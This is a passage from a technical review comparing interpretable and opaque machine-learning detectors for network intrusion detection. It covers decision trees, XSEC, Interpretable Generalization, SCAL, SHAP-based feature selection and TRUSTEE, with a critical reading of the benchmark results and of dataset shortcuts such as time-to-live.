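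She explains this with the "Rashomon set", the set of all models whose accuracy comes close to the best. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) adds the condition that the outcome must be noisy. When the same inputs can lead to different outcomes, no model can do very well, and many perform about equally well. She accepts that neural networks dominate when the inputs determine the answer, as when a photograph either contains a chair or doesn't.

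Intrusion detection could fall on either side of this line, depending on the data. Flow tables are noisy because a forgetful employee's failed login and a password guesser's may produce identical flow records. The contents of the packets, or the sequence of many flows, may distinguish the two. Rudin's theory therefore gives more reason to expect a good readable model for flow tables than for raw traffic.

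Critics doubt that such models perform well enough on complex data. *Transparent AI* (2025) says simple models can match complex ones where the relationships are simple, but warns of a larger performance gap with high-dimensional data and subtle patterns, both of which can occur in network traffic. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* adds that many real problems cannot be modelled adequately with readable algorithms, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever produces the best outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. A security team could make the same argument for an opaque detector. Pai, Kang and Chung (2024), who designed a readable detector themselves, write in *An Interpretable Generalization Mechanism for Accurately Detecting Anomaly* that linear models, decision trees and additive models often fall short of neural networks.

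Under the test in *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a dataset has a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when none of the accurate models is interpretable. The results vary by dataset. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque ensembles were more accurate, but the loss from using a readable model was limited.

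On network data, *IDSForge* (2026) compares six types of model on eight flow features from CIC-IDS2017. Tree models had the highest F1, and linear and neural models did worse. The paper suggests this is because harmless values of each feature fall within limited ranges, which a tree can separate with simple cut-offs. The tree program listed is CART, so readable models did best here even in the kind of comparison Rudin thought unfair to them. But the test used a random 9:1 split, so flows from one attack could land in both training and test data. *IDSForge* also deploys 15,850 rules for this dataset, so an analyst can read any one rule but hardly the whole set.

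### Trees, rule lists and additive models on one flow

Suppose a Slowloris flow lasts 240 seconds. The client sends 25 packets about 10 seconds apart, with 1,500 bytes in total and a single SYN flag. The three standard kinds of readable model would each process this flow differently. The thresholds and scores below are invented for illustration.

A decision tree checks one condition at a time. A small tree might first check whether the flow lasted more than 60 seconds. This one did, so the tree checks whether the client sent fewer than 5,000 bytes, and then whether the mean gap between packets was longer than 5 seconds. The flow meets all three conditions and reaches a leaf. If 98 of the 100 training flows in that leaf were attacks, the tree raises an alert with an attack probability of 0.98. The analyst can follow all three checks and see that an idle remote-login session might reach the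 same leaf and cause a false alarm.

A rule list is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first one that applies decides:

1. If the flow has more than 50 SYN flags, it is an attack.
2. Otherwise, if it lasted more than 60 seconds and the client sent fewer than 5,000 bytes, it is an attack.
3. Otherwise, it is harmless.

The Slowloris flow has one SYN flag, so it does not match the first rule but does match the second. A full explanation includes the fact that the first rule did not match, so the explanation gets longer for flows that match far down a long list.

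An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the values. Its score is

score = β₀ + f₁(duration) + f₂(bytes) + f₃(mean gap).

Suppose β₀ is −4.0 and the curves give +2.5 for 240 seconds, +1.0 for 1,500 bytes and +2.0 for a 10-second gap. The score is the sum, 1.5, and the usual conversion 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)) gives a probability of 0.82. These contributions are the terms that the model adds, so they involve no approximation, although they look like SHAP values. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the explainable boosting machine, a well-known version of this model, as comparable in accuracy to XGBoost and random forests.

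An additive model is more flexible than logistic regression, which requires each curve to be a straight line. Rudin considers this difference large, and it may help explain why logistic regression did so much worse than a decision tree in Campos's experiment on CIC-IDS2017. But a purely additive model cannot represent features that reinforce each other. Suppose the true probabilities of an attack match the four scores in the earlier SYN example: 0.05 with neither of two warning signs, 0.45 or 0.15 with only one, and 0.85 with both. An additive model that fits the first three exactly gives 0.73 for the last. Some versions add curves for pairs of features, which helps but makes the model harder to read.

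How readable these models are depends on their size. Rudin notes that people can handle about seven items at once, and she defines the training problem so that every extra rule has a price:

minimise (1/n) × (number of misclassified training examples) + λ × (size of the model).

Here *n* is the number of training examples. If λ is 0.01, a new rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point. CART picks one good split after another instead of solving this problem, and Rudin says such methods may use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. CORELS, a program that finds the best rule list, solved the problem in under a minute for data on defendants in Florida. It produced three rules about age, sex and past offences, with error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

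The penalty per rule is a problem for intrusion detection because it discourages rules for rare attacks. The main NSL-KDD file has only 52 user-to-root attacks among its 125,973 records. With λ at 0.01, a rule would have to correct about 1,260 records to be worth adding. Even a perfect rule for all 52 attacks would be worth adding only if λ were below about 0.0004, and a penalty that low could also let many other small rules into the list.

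*No silver bullet* raises a different objection, that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition and that such models also need explaining. Suppose, for example, that a decision tree first checks whether a flow goes to port 80 and then, on both branches, whether it has more than 50 SYN flags. The path for a SYN flood to a web server includes "port 80", but the tree would have raised the same alert on any port. An analyst who reads the path as the reason for the alert would give the port too much weight.

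### XSEC

A neural network can also be built to be partly readable. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) presents XSEC, a network that classifies a flow by comparing parts of it with learned examples called prototypes. It adapts a design from image recognition that Rudin helped to develop, in which a network might recognise a bird because its head resembles that of a known species. Image patches are easy to show to a person, but a flow record has none, so XSEC has to learn which features belong together.

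Each class has *k* prototypes, normally ten, and each prototype has its own mask. A mask is a list of numbers, one per feature, that are close to 1 for the features it keeps and close to 0 for the rest. Intrusion detection has two classes and 39 features, so there are 20 prototypes and 20 masks of 39 numbers each. The masks don't change after training, so XSEC applies the same ones to every flow. It classifies a flow *x* in four steps.

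1. Multiply the flow by each mask mⱼ, which gives qⱼ = x ⊙ mⱼ, a copy of the flow with most features set to zero.
2. Pass each qⱼ through a small neural network *f*, the encoder, which turns it into a list of 128 numbers.
3. Measure the distance dⱼ between this list and the prototype pⱼ, and convert it into a similarity score, sⱼ = log[(dⱼ² + 1) / (dⱼ² + ε)], where ε is a small constant.
4. Combine the similarity scores into one total per class, and turn the totals into probabilities.

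The score is high for a close match and falls towards zero as the distance grows. If ε is 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.2 and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.69. In the last step, each prototype starts with a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the other. If the attack prototypes score 8 in total and the harmless ones 2, the attack class gets 8 − 1 = 7 and the harmless class gets 2 − 4 = −2, so XSEC raises an alert.

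Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms. N is the number of training flows.

| Term | What it adds up | Purpose | Weight for intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log of the probability given to the true class, averaged over N | Correct labels | 1.0 |
| Sparsity | ‖mⱼ‖², averaged over masks | Few features in each mask | 5.0 |
| Cluster | Smallest dⱼ² to a prototype of the flow's own class, averaged over N | At least one close match | 0.8 |
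| Binary mask | ‖mⱼ ⊙ (1 − mⱼ)‖² | Mask values near 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| Mask similarity | Cosine similarity of every pair of masks | Different features in different masks | 0.5 |

The binary term is zero for a mask value of 0 or 1 and largest for a value of 0.5, which would let through half of a packet count. The similarity term offsets the sparsity term, which alone would favour empty masks. When Shreekumar and colleagues removed the similarity term, the model learned all-zero masks on a phishing dataset. Removing the sparsity, binary or cluster term made explanations less faithful on several datasets. After this stage, they freeze everything except the final weights, which they tune with a penalty on links between a prototype and the wrong class.

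To explain an alert, XSEC takes the *n* best-matching prototypes of the predicted class and adds up their masks, each multiplied by its similarity score:

w = Σ sᵢ × mᵢ.

Suppose *n* is 3 and the best matches score 5, 3 and 2. The first match's mask selects duration and packet count, the second's selects duration and bytes, and the third's selects TCP flags. Duration gets a weight of 8 (5 + 3), packet count 5, bytes 3 and flags 2. The sum uses only values already available from the prediction, so XSEC needs no altered copies of the flow and gives the same explanation every time.

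This is still less readable than a small tree. The masks show which features reached the encoder, but not how the encoder, an ordinary neural network, used them. Every feature in a mask gets the same credit, even if the encoder almost ignores it. With ten fixed masks per class and three used at a time, at most 120 combinations are available to explain every attack. In the case study, XSEC put a flow's minimum time-to-live among its top features, which may be a result of how the dataset was made.

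On intrusion detection, XSEC was slightly less accurate than three of the four other networks and more accurate than the fourth, a transformer. The data were 10,000 harmless and 10,000 attack flows from a version of UNSW-NB15, with 20% held back for testing.

| Detector | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSEC | 99.15% | 99.40% | 1.10% |
| Feed-forward network | 99.42% | 99.80% | 0.95% |
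| Convolutional network | 99.45% | 99.85% | 0.95% |
| ProtoPNet (the image design, adapted) | 99.47% | 99.80% | 0.85% |
| Transformer | 96.85% | 99.40% | 5.70% |

XSEC trails the best baseline by only 0.32 percentage points, but its false-positive rate is about 29% higher. On a network with a million harmless flows a day, that would mean 11,000 false alarms instead of 8,500. XSEC also missed three times as many attacks. These ratios are based on very small counts, though. The test set had 2,000 harmless flows and 2,000 attacks, so XSEC raised 22 false alarms to the baseline's 17 and missed 12 attacks to the baseline's 4. A different random sample might narrow or widen the gap.

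Choosing the number of prototypes, *k*, involves a trade-off in XSEC. Shreekumar and colleagues trained versions with different values of *k* on the same intrusion data.

| Prototypes per class | Accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62.65% | 50.10% |
| 5 | 86.05% | 27.90% |
| 10 | 99.15% | 1.10% |
| 20 | 99.33% | 1.00% |
| 30 | 99.47% | 0.90% |

With 30 prototypes, XSEC makes up the missing 0.32 points and equals the best baseline's accuracy, but its explanations become less faithful. Shreekumar and colleagues measured this fidelity with tests such as randomising the features that an explanation ranked highest and checking whether the prediction changed. Fidelity dropped above ten prototypes on most of their datasets, and most sharply on the two network datasets. The researchers suggest that many prototypes spread over few features no longer form a useful set of examples.

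All the baselines are neural networks, so the experiment can't show whether a decision tree or an additive model would have matched XSEC. The other network test, on NSL-KDD, includes only attack types with at least 3,000 records, which excludes user-to-root attacks, the class on which deep detectors did badly in Ayan and colleagues' experiment.

### Interpretable Generalization

Pai and colleagues' detector, Interpretable Generalization, collects combinations of feature values that occur only in attacks or only in harmless traffic. It uses no neural network. It first rounds each number to a coarse level, so that a flow becomes a set of labels such as "TCP", "port 80" and "long duration". It then records the labels shared by each pair of harmless training flows, and does the same for the attacks. Finally, it discards any combination that also occurs in a flow of the other class.

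For example, suppose two attacks in the training data are {TCP, port 80, long, few bytes} and {TCP, port 8080, long, few bytes}. They share {TCP, long, few bytes}. If no harmless flow contains all three labels, this becomes an attack pattern. A new flow {TCP, port 443, long, few bytes} matches it, and the pattern adds its frequency times the square of its length to the attack score, here 1 × 3² = 9. If the flow matches no harmless pattern, its harmless score is 0. Three rules then decide:

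1. If the attack score is at least as high as the harmless score, the flow is an attack.
2. If both scores are zero, the flow is an attack.
3. If the harmless score is unusually low compared with the average, the flow is an attack even if its attack score is lower still.

The last two rules are meant to catch new kinds of attack. They will probably also flag harmless traffic of kinds missing from the training data, which could be a problem on a network that changes often.

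Pai and colleagues trained on 10% of each dataset and tested on the rest. Accuracy was 0.939 on 15,000 records from NSL-KDD, 0.989 on 14,174 from UNSW-NB15 and 0.981 on UKM-IDS20, a dataset from the National University of Malaysia. They compare these results with figures copied from papers that used different features and splits. The best of those figures on NSL-KDD is 99.86%, well above their own. One of their tables also swaps the precision and recall values given in another. The reported accuracy is consistent with the table that gives UNSW-NB15 a recall of 0.9997 and a precision of 0.9656, so the errors on that dataset are nearly all false alarms.

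*Multi-Granular Discretization for Interpretable Generalization in Precise Cyberattack Identification* (Chung, Huang and Pai, 2025), one of two follow-up papers that year, describes a version that rounds each number at several levels of detail instead of one. On UKM-IDS20, average precision rose from 0.896 to 0.941. With 10% of the data used for training, false alarms fell from roughly 213 to 114, but missed attacks rose from about 7 to 36. The paper compares the method only with the earlier version, on this one dataset, so the results don't measure the gap to a deep detector.

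Huang, Chung and Pai (2025), in *GPU-Accelerated Interpretable Generalization for Rapid Cyberattack Detection and Forensics*, run the method on a graphics card, which lets them use all 148,517 records of NSL-KDD. Training on 10% of the records took 18 minutes and gave an accuracy of 0.967. This is not directly comparable with the 0.824 that Mane and Rao's deep network reached, because Mane and Rao tested on the official test file, whereas this experiment drew its training and test records from the whole dataset.

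The same paper reports pattern counts that are high for a model meant to be readable. On the UNSW-NB15 sample, 1,417 training records produce 394,713 patterns, and training on 90% of the sample produces 8.3 million. An analyst can check any single pattern and be sure that it occurs in only one class of the training data. But the method classifies a flow by adding up every pattern the flow matches, so a complete explanation of one alert could be very long.

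### Divide-and-conquer trees

*Robust and Explainable Divide-and-Conquer Learning for Intrusion Detection* (Zhou, Hamlen and colleagues, 2026) tests readable models on the kind of data where critics expect them to fail. The method, SCAL, takes as input 1,500 bytes of raw packet contents and four other features, such as packet length and protocol. It leaves out addresses and ports so that the models can't learn them as shortcuts.

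SCAL splits the problem into smaller ones and trains a decision tree for each. To find the split, it builds a separate compression program for every class of traffic and compresses each packet with all of them. A packet compresses well with the program for traffic that resembles it, so the compressed lengths serve as a fingerprint. SCAL groups classes with highly correlated fingerprints. Attacks such as Hulk, GoldenEye and Slowloris, which all exhaust a server, are natural candidates for one group. A program called the distributor sends each new packet to a group, and that group's tree classifies it. If splitting brings no benefit, SCAL leaves the problem whole.

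Zhou and colleagues' reason for grouping similar classes is that separate models would often both claim the same packet. Their experiments support this. On UNSW-NB15, random groups gave an F1 of 0.669, compared with 0.713 for SCAL's groups. These are the F1 scores for the main models:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Deep network | Random forest | XGBoost | SCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.429 | 0.363 | 0.693 | 0.689 | 0.713 |
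| CIC-IDS2017 | 0.606 | 0.520 | 0.701 | 0.691 | 0.735 |
| IoT network traffic | 0.462 | 0.424 | 0.859 | 0.778 | 0.860 |
| VNAT (types of application, no attacks) | 0.420 | 0.682 | 0.730 | 0.774 | 0.770 |

The deep network did much worse than the trees, although raw packet contents should suit it. Zhou and colleagues don't describe its layers or tuning, so it may be a weak example of a deep detector. They also don't compare against a single decision tree, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from dividing the problem. The IoT result suggests that a single tree can sometimes do well without that division. SCAL found no useful split there, so it used one tree of about 250 nodes, which matched a random forest that took more than 250 times as much memory.

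On the other datasets the trees were too large to read, some with hundreds of thousands of nodes. Zhou and colleagues pruned them with a program that cuts a tree down while preserving its accuracy. On CIC-IDS2017, pruning left 177 nodes and didn't reduce accuracy, but F1 dropped because the program had removed branches for rare attacks. The score of 0.735 therefore belongs to the unpruned tree, which is too large to read. On VNAT, pruning to 122 nodes reduced neither accuracy nor F1, but VNAT contains no attacks.

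Rudin's claim is about features that mean something to people, such as a flow's duration, so it doesn't cover trees built on raw bytes, even small ones. A condition such as "byte 412 is greater than 96" is easy to follow, but it gives an analyst little idea of what the sender was trying to do.

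## Third view: explanations can make a detector more accurate

Supporters of the third view use explanations to change the detector, expecting it to catch more attacks or raise fewer false alarms. They argue that a network easily learns coincidences. An NSL-KDD record has 122 inputs once each category, such as a service name, has its own column, but the main file has only 52 user-to-root attacks. Some columns will separate those 52 records from the rest by chance, and the network will use them. Attributions can show an engineer which columns the network uses. The engineer can then delete some of them, build the explanation into training, or study the explanations of the detector's mistakes.

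To show that explanations make a detector more accurate, a study needs a baseline that differs only in the use of explanations, a gain larger than the variation between repeated training runs, and test data that was not used to make any choices. Few studies meet all three conditions.

### Removing features with low attributions

The engineer trains a detector on all features, computes attributions for several thousand flows and averages their absolute values for each feature. Without absolute values, a feature that raises some scores and lowers others could average out to zero. She then removes the features with the lowest averages and retrains the detector.

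In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) tried this on NSL-KDD, CIC-IDS2017, UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They ranked the features on 5,000 flows separate from the test data, then removed features until the macro-F1 of a small random forest had fallen by more than 0.01. They retrained four kinds of classifier, including a deep network, on the remaining features and compared each with the same classifier trained on all the features.

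| Ranking method | Inputs removed | Median change in weighted F1 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, protocol-aware | 85.3% | −0.68 |
| Integrated Gradients, protocol-aware | 90.5% | −0.89 |
| SHAP, standard | 86.5% | −1.88 |
| Integrated Gradients, standard | 88.5% | −2.25 |
| LIME, protocol-aware | 84.3% | −4.27 |
| Spearman correlation | 80.6% | −0.70 |
| Principal component analysis | 80.6% | −0.69 |

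All the attributions in the table explain a deep network. The protocol-aware versions use more realistic comparison flows. For example, Integrated Gradients starts from a real training flow near the decision threshold instead of a row of zeros.

All 16 methods, including those not shown here, had a median loss. The procedure makes a loss likely because it stops only after the forest has got worse. It therefore shows how many features a detector can do without, but is a poor test of whether removing a few would help. The last two rows show that attributions add fairly little here. Spearman correlation, an ordinary statistic, removed 80.6% of the inputs at almost the same loss as the best version of SHAP, which removed 85.3%. El-Mahmoud and colleagues don't report the variation between runs, so differences of a few hundredths of a point can't be distinguished from noise.

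A small drop in weighted F1 can also hide a detector's failure to detect a rare attack. The official NSL-KDD test file has 200 user-to-root records out of 22,544. If a detector's F1 on that class fell from 0.50 to zero, its weighted F1 would drop by 0.44 points. Macro-F1 would show the change, but the experiment uses it only for the small forest, not for the retrained classifiers.

Nawasra and Abualkibash (2026), in *Towards Lightweight IoT Intrusion Detection*, found no gain on CICIoT2023 either. They ranked 38 features by a random forest's own importance scores, then used SHAP to check the result. Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines true and false positives and negatives into a score that is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing. It was 0.9747 with all 38 features, 0.9744 with 15 and 0.9622 with three. The precision and recall they report imply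 about 95 false alarms on 17,794 harmless records with three features, compared with about 21 with all 38.

*Explainable AI for Enhancing IDS Against Advanced Persistent Kill Chain* (2025) deals with advanced persistent threats, which are long, stealthy intrusions that proceed in stages. It reports that SHAP chose better features than filter methods, which score each feature's statistical relation to the label, and embedded methods, which select features during training. With 12 features, XGBoost reached an F1 of 94%. This supports using SHAP to choose features, but showing that using fewer features detects more attacks would take a comparison with the full set.

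Shaker, Al-Musawi and Hassan (2025) cut 77 features to four in *A Lightweight IDS for Early APT Detection* and report 97% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 98%. They describe this as maintaining performance. Their data contain 307,817 harmless flows and 150 attack flows. They held back 20% for testing, so the test had about 30 attacks. Finding all 30 with one false alarm would give these scores. All the attack flows come from one backdoor in one file-transfer program, so the four features may be of little use for detecting other intrusions.

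### Why ranking on the whole dataset leaks

Shaker and colleagues averaged the SHAP values over all samples in the dataset, including the test flows. This is a form of leakage, because the test flows influence which features the detector keeps.

Choosing features with the test data can make useless features look accurate. Suppose a test set has ten flows, five of them attacks, and 1,000 yes/no features filled in by coin toss. Each feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten labels, so on average about one will. Anyone who picks features using these ten flows may find it and report perfect detection, although it would be right only half the time on new traffic. Ranking features on the training and test flows together reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

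With SHAP, the damage depends on whether the explained model was trained on the test flows. If it wasn't, the test labels don't affect the ranking, and the test flows affect only which inputs the SHAP values are averaged over. If it was, the test labels also influence the ranking. The remedy is to rank features using only the training data and to repeat the ranking in every round of cross-validation, where each part of the data serves as the test set in turn.

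Nawasra and Abualkibash used the same 35,588 records for ranking and for cross-validation. The effect of this reuse is probably small because they had many records and few features. It would be larger for rare attacks, where detection most needs improvement.

### Training with explanations

An attention layer learns how much weight to give each part of the input, and these weights can serve as an explanation. In *ROULETTE*, Andresini, Appice and colleagues (2022) built an early attention-based detector that classifies a flow in five steps.

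1. Write the features into the pixels of a small square image, placing correlated features next to each other.
2. Run learned filters over the image to produce several filtered copies, X.
3. Compute a weight between 0 and 1 for every pixel of every copy and multiply: X′ = σ(conv(X)) ⊙ X, where conv is another learned filter, σ squeezes its output into that range and ⊙ multiplies matching pixels.
4. Average the copies into a single map, which is the explanation.
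5. Name the type of traffic from this map alone.

During training, a second output learns the easier task of telling attacks from harmless traffic. The network minimises λ × H_m + (1 − λ) × H_b, where H_m is the error in naming the type, H_b is the error on the easier task and λ sets the balance between them. Andresini and colleagues removed each addition in turn and tested on the official test files, so their baselines are nearly suitable for the comparison.

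| Version | Macro-F1 on NSL-KDD | Macro-F1 on UNSW-NB15 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 0.503 | 0.393 |
| Attention only | 0.579 | 0.391 |
| Second output only | 0.558 | 0.391 |
| Both | 0.613 | 0.424 |

Attention alone helped on NSL-KDD and made no real difference on UNSW-NB15. Nearly half of the total gain on NSL-KDD came from remote-to-local attacks, in which an outsider gains access to a machine. F1 on these attacks rose from 0.08 to 0.33, which is still poor. Andresini and colleagues do not report how much the scores varied between runs. Routine design choices changed the scores by similar amounts. For example, replacing dropout, a standard safeguard against overfitting, with another safeguard lowered macro-F1 by about 0.05 on both datasets. The attention layer also adds parameters to the network, so a control with an extra layer of the same size that explains nothing would show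 whether the explanation itself had helped.

They also grouped flows by similarity, once using the original images and once using the attention maps, and gave each group the label of its most common class. The maps separated the classes better, with a macro-F1 of 0.41 on the NSL-KDD test file compared with 0.35 for the images. This is unsurprising because the network had learned the maps from labelled data, but it suggests that explanations could be useful inputs for another model. The thesis *Exploring Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Telecommunication Networks* develops this idea by adding a second model, trained without labels, that uses explanations of the first detector's output to improve the result. Such a model could, for example, flag a "harmless" classification that rests on an unusual combination of features.

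*PANACEA* (Al-Essa, Andresini and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations to choose the members of an ensemble. An ensemble benefits when its members make different mistakes. If three detectors are each right 90% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 97.2% of the time, but if they all err on the same flows, the vote is also right 90% of the time. *PANACEA* measures how much each input feature affects each network's accuracy and keeps networks that rely on different features. The published code uses the explanation library DALEX, and its datasets include NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15.

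The networks in PANACEA also undergo adversarial training, which adds slightly altered examples designed to fool them. *PANACEA* (2024) reports better accuracy from combining adversarial training, ensembling and explanations. Isolating the explanations' contribution requires a comparison with an ensemble of the same size, trained in the same way, but with randomly chosen members. Networks that rely on different features can still make the same mistakes, because traffic features overlap heavily. One network might use a flow's packet count and another its byte count, and both would miss the same short attack.

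An engineer can also penalise a network during training for relying on features that it should not use:

loss = classification error + λ × Σ (∂F/∂xⱼ)².

Here F is the detector's score, the sum covers only the forbidden features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a network's score rises by 3 for each unit of a forbidden feature and λ is 0.1, the penalty adds 0.9 to the loss. Training can reduce the penalty by shifting weight to other features. The penalty would suit Tan and colleagues' Wi-Fi detector, which had learned to treat the radio channel as a sign of attack.

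For a table of features, deleting the column is simpler than adding a penalty. A penalty is better when the feature is useful for some traffic and misleading for the rest, because the engineer can apply it only to the misleading flows. With either approach, the network can still use a substitute. For example, if the attacks on unusual channels also came late in the recording, the network could use elapsed time instead of the channel.

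As with deleting a feature, the detector may then score lower on the original dataset and improve only on other traffic.

### Repairing errors

The most direct way to improve a detector with explanations is to explain its mistakes. An engineer collects the errors, explains each one, looks for a common cause, changes the features, data or training, and tests the result on new traffic. *ROULETTE* describes two early attempts. Marino and colleagues (2018) looked for the smallest changes to a misclassified flow that would make the detector classify it correctly. Caforio and colleagues (2021) combined visual explanations with a search for similar known flows to revise the network's decisions.

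Sutradhar and Venkatesh (2026), in *Systematically Optimized CNN-Transformer with Focal Loss for Imbalanced Intrusion Detection on NSL-KDD*, apply explanations to the rare attacks that deep detectors tend to miss. They combine a convolutional network with a transformer and keep the 35 inputs that XGBoost ranked highest on the training data. To make the network concentrate on difficult records, they train it with focal loss,

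FL = −(1 − p)^γ × log(p),

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. With γ at 1.5, a record that the network already gets right with 90% confidence counts for about 3% of its usual loss, while one with 10% confidence still counts for about 85%.

The F1 for user-to-root attacks rose from 0.457 with ordinary loss to 0.697. The reported precision and recall imply these counts for the 50 such attacks in the test set:

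| Training | Attacks found | Attacks missed | Other records wrongly labelled user-to-root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 45 | 5 | 102 |
| Focal loss | 31 | 19 | 8 |

The higher F1 comes from far fewer false alarms, but the model also misses 14 more attacks. A security team worried about intruders gaining administrator privileges might prefer the baseline.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. Sutradhar and Venkatesh tested several values of γ, with and without SMOTE, a method that creates artificial examples of rare classes, and chose the final combination by its results on the test set. For SMOTE with γ at 1.5, they report an F1 of 0.562 in one comparison and 0.391 in another. This unexplained difference of 0.17 is about 70% as large as the 0.24 gain. They also report identical baseline scores in two comparisons, one described as without SMOTE and the other as with it, so the gain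 may come partly from dropping SMOTE. Their scores are hard to compare with those of ROULETTE because their test set, which has 29,704 records, is not the official file.

The explanations played no part in this improvement, because Sutradhar and Venkatesh applied SHAP to the finished model. One of the cases they explained was a harmless connection that the model had labelled as a user-to-root attack. The largest contributions were +5.15 from the connection being a file transfer and +2.70 from a high share of connections with the same source port. They conclude that some harmless file transfers resemble the attacks the model learned, but they do not use this finding to change the model.

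An engineer could take it further by adding harmless file transfers to the training data, much as Wei and colleagues did when they cut one group of false alarms by retraining. She could also check the choice of inputs. XGBoost's ranking adds up how much each feature reduces the training error, so a feature that matters only for a very rare class ranks low, even if it identifies that class well. One such feature may be the column that records whether the connection obtained an administrator's command shell, which Andresini and colleagues found among the features that ROULETTE weighted for user-to-root attacks. If the cut to 35 inputs removed that column, she could easily test whether restoring it helps.

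## Fourth view: benchmark accuracy is too unreliable to show a trade-off

The fourth view is that benchmark scores cannot show whether transparency reduces accuracy, because the test data contain clues that have nothing to do with attacks. A decision tree can learn such a shortcut as easily as a deep network. Both then score close to 100%, and the gap between them depends on the few records where the shortcut fails. For example, XSEC's gap of 0.32 percentage points in its intrusion test was 13 flows out of 4,000, and the ranking could easily be different on another network.

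### The time-to-live shortcut in UNSW-NB15

The data in that test contain a shortcut of this kind. Each router lowers a packet's time-to-live value by one, so the value on arrival depends on the sender's operating system and the number of routers along the way. Shreekumar and colleagues found that most harmless flows in their version of UNSW-NB15 have a minimum value of 31, while attack flows tend to have higher values, such as 254. Packets that start at 32 and 255 would have these values after one router. The values reflect the setup of the test network, and a detector can score highly by using them.

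XSEC's explanations show this problem in the case study, where minimum time-to-live is among the top three features for both a harmless flow with a value of 31 and an attack with a value of 254. XSEC's mistakes follow the same pattern: it passed an attack with a value of 31 as harmless and flagged a harmless flow with a value of 254. Shreekumar and colleagues say that the pattern is specific to this dataset, but they treat its appearance in the explanations as a sign that XSEC works well. The pattern is also a reason not to install XSEC on a network where ordinary traffic arrives with high values.

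LIME and SHAP ranked the feature between 8th and 31st for the same two flows. They were explaining a different network, which may have relied less on the feature, so the ranks don't show which method is more faithful.

*Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) measured how this shortcut affects accuracy. In UNSW-NB15, the protocol and time-to-live features alone separate attacks from harmless traffic with 98% accuracy. A model using only these features would be one or two percentage points behind the detectors in Shreekumar and colleagues' comparison, although the two studies used different samples. Flood and colleagues also changed the protocol, time-to-live and round-trip-time features of attack records to resemble those of harmless ones. Every model they tested then classified all the altered attacks as harmless.

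### How TRUSTEE works

XSEC produces its explanations as part of each prediction, but most detectors don't. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) presents TRUSTEE, a program that imitates an existing detector with a decision tree so that an expert can look for shortcuts in the tree. TRUSTEE needs only input data, normally the detector's training data, and the detector's predictions on that data. The procedure has seven steps, with the suggested settings in brackets.

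1. Run the detector on the data and record its answers.
2. Draw a random sample of these records (30%) and split it into a training part and a test part.
3. Fit a decision tree to the detector's answers in the training part, ignoring the true labels.
4. Find the test records on which the tree and the detector disagree. Add them, with the detector's answers, to the data for the next round, so that later trees concentrate on them.
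5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 (50 times) and keep the tree that best matches the detector.
6. Prune this tree to the few branches that classify the most records (ten branches).
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 (ten times) and keep the tree that agrees most with the others.

Jacobs and colleagues call the match in step 5 fidelity. For a classifier, fidelity is an F1 score calculated with the detector's answers in place of the true labels, so a tree with a fidelity of 1 also reproduces the detector's mistakes. For a detector that outputs a number, such as Kitsune's reconstruction error, fidelity is R², the share of the variation in that number that the tree accounts for.

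Step 7 guards against keeping a tree that is misleading because of an unlucky sample. Suppose trees A and B give the same answer on 95% of records, A and C on 90%, and B and C on 85%. Average agreement is 92.5% for A, 90% for B and 87.5% for C, so TRUSTEE keeps A, the tree with the highest average. When Jacobs and colleagues ran the procedure 50 times without this step, most trees agreed closely, but a few agreed with the rest on only about 80% of records.

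TRUSTEE then produces a trust report, which shows the tree, the share of traffic that follows each branch, and the distribution of the features the tree uses. An expert checks the report for three problems. If a handful of features classifies almost everything, the detector may have learned a shortcut, though the task may also be easy. If retraining the detector without those features hardly changes its accuracy, the data probably contain many interchangeable clues. If the features take values that real traffic would not have, the detector may fail outside the test network. Any one of these problems is enough reason to distrust a detector, but a detector with none of them may still be unsound.

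The tree is a surrogate, so Rudin's objection applies to it. It may match the detector's answers but compute them differently. Jacobs and colleagues therefore test what the tree suggests by running the original detector on altered or newly collected traffic.

### Shortcuts that TRUSTEE found

One of their cases is a convolutional network that separates VPN traffic, which travels through an encrypted tunnel, from other traffic. It reads the first 784 bytes of each session, and its published precision and recall are at least 99.9%. TRUSTEE's tree reproduced every answer with only three decision nodes, all of which tested bytes near the start of the file. The non-VPN recordings always include an Ethernet header, but about 90% of the VPN recordings do not, so the same byte position usually has a different meaning in each class. Byte 49 is the protocol number in most VPN samples and part of a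 machine's hardware address in the others. Both models are recognising a file format, so their equal accuracy does not show that a transparent model can match a deep network at detecting VPN traffic.

Even this tree, which had perfect fidelity, did not capture everything the network relied on. When Jacobs and colleagues altered the three bytes, the network's average F1 stayed at 0.955. It fell to 0.734 when they altered the first 64 bytes and to 0.398 when they altered the first 128.

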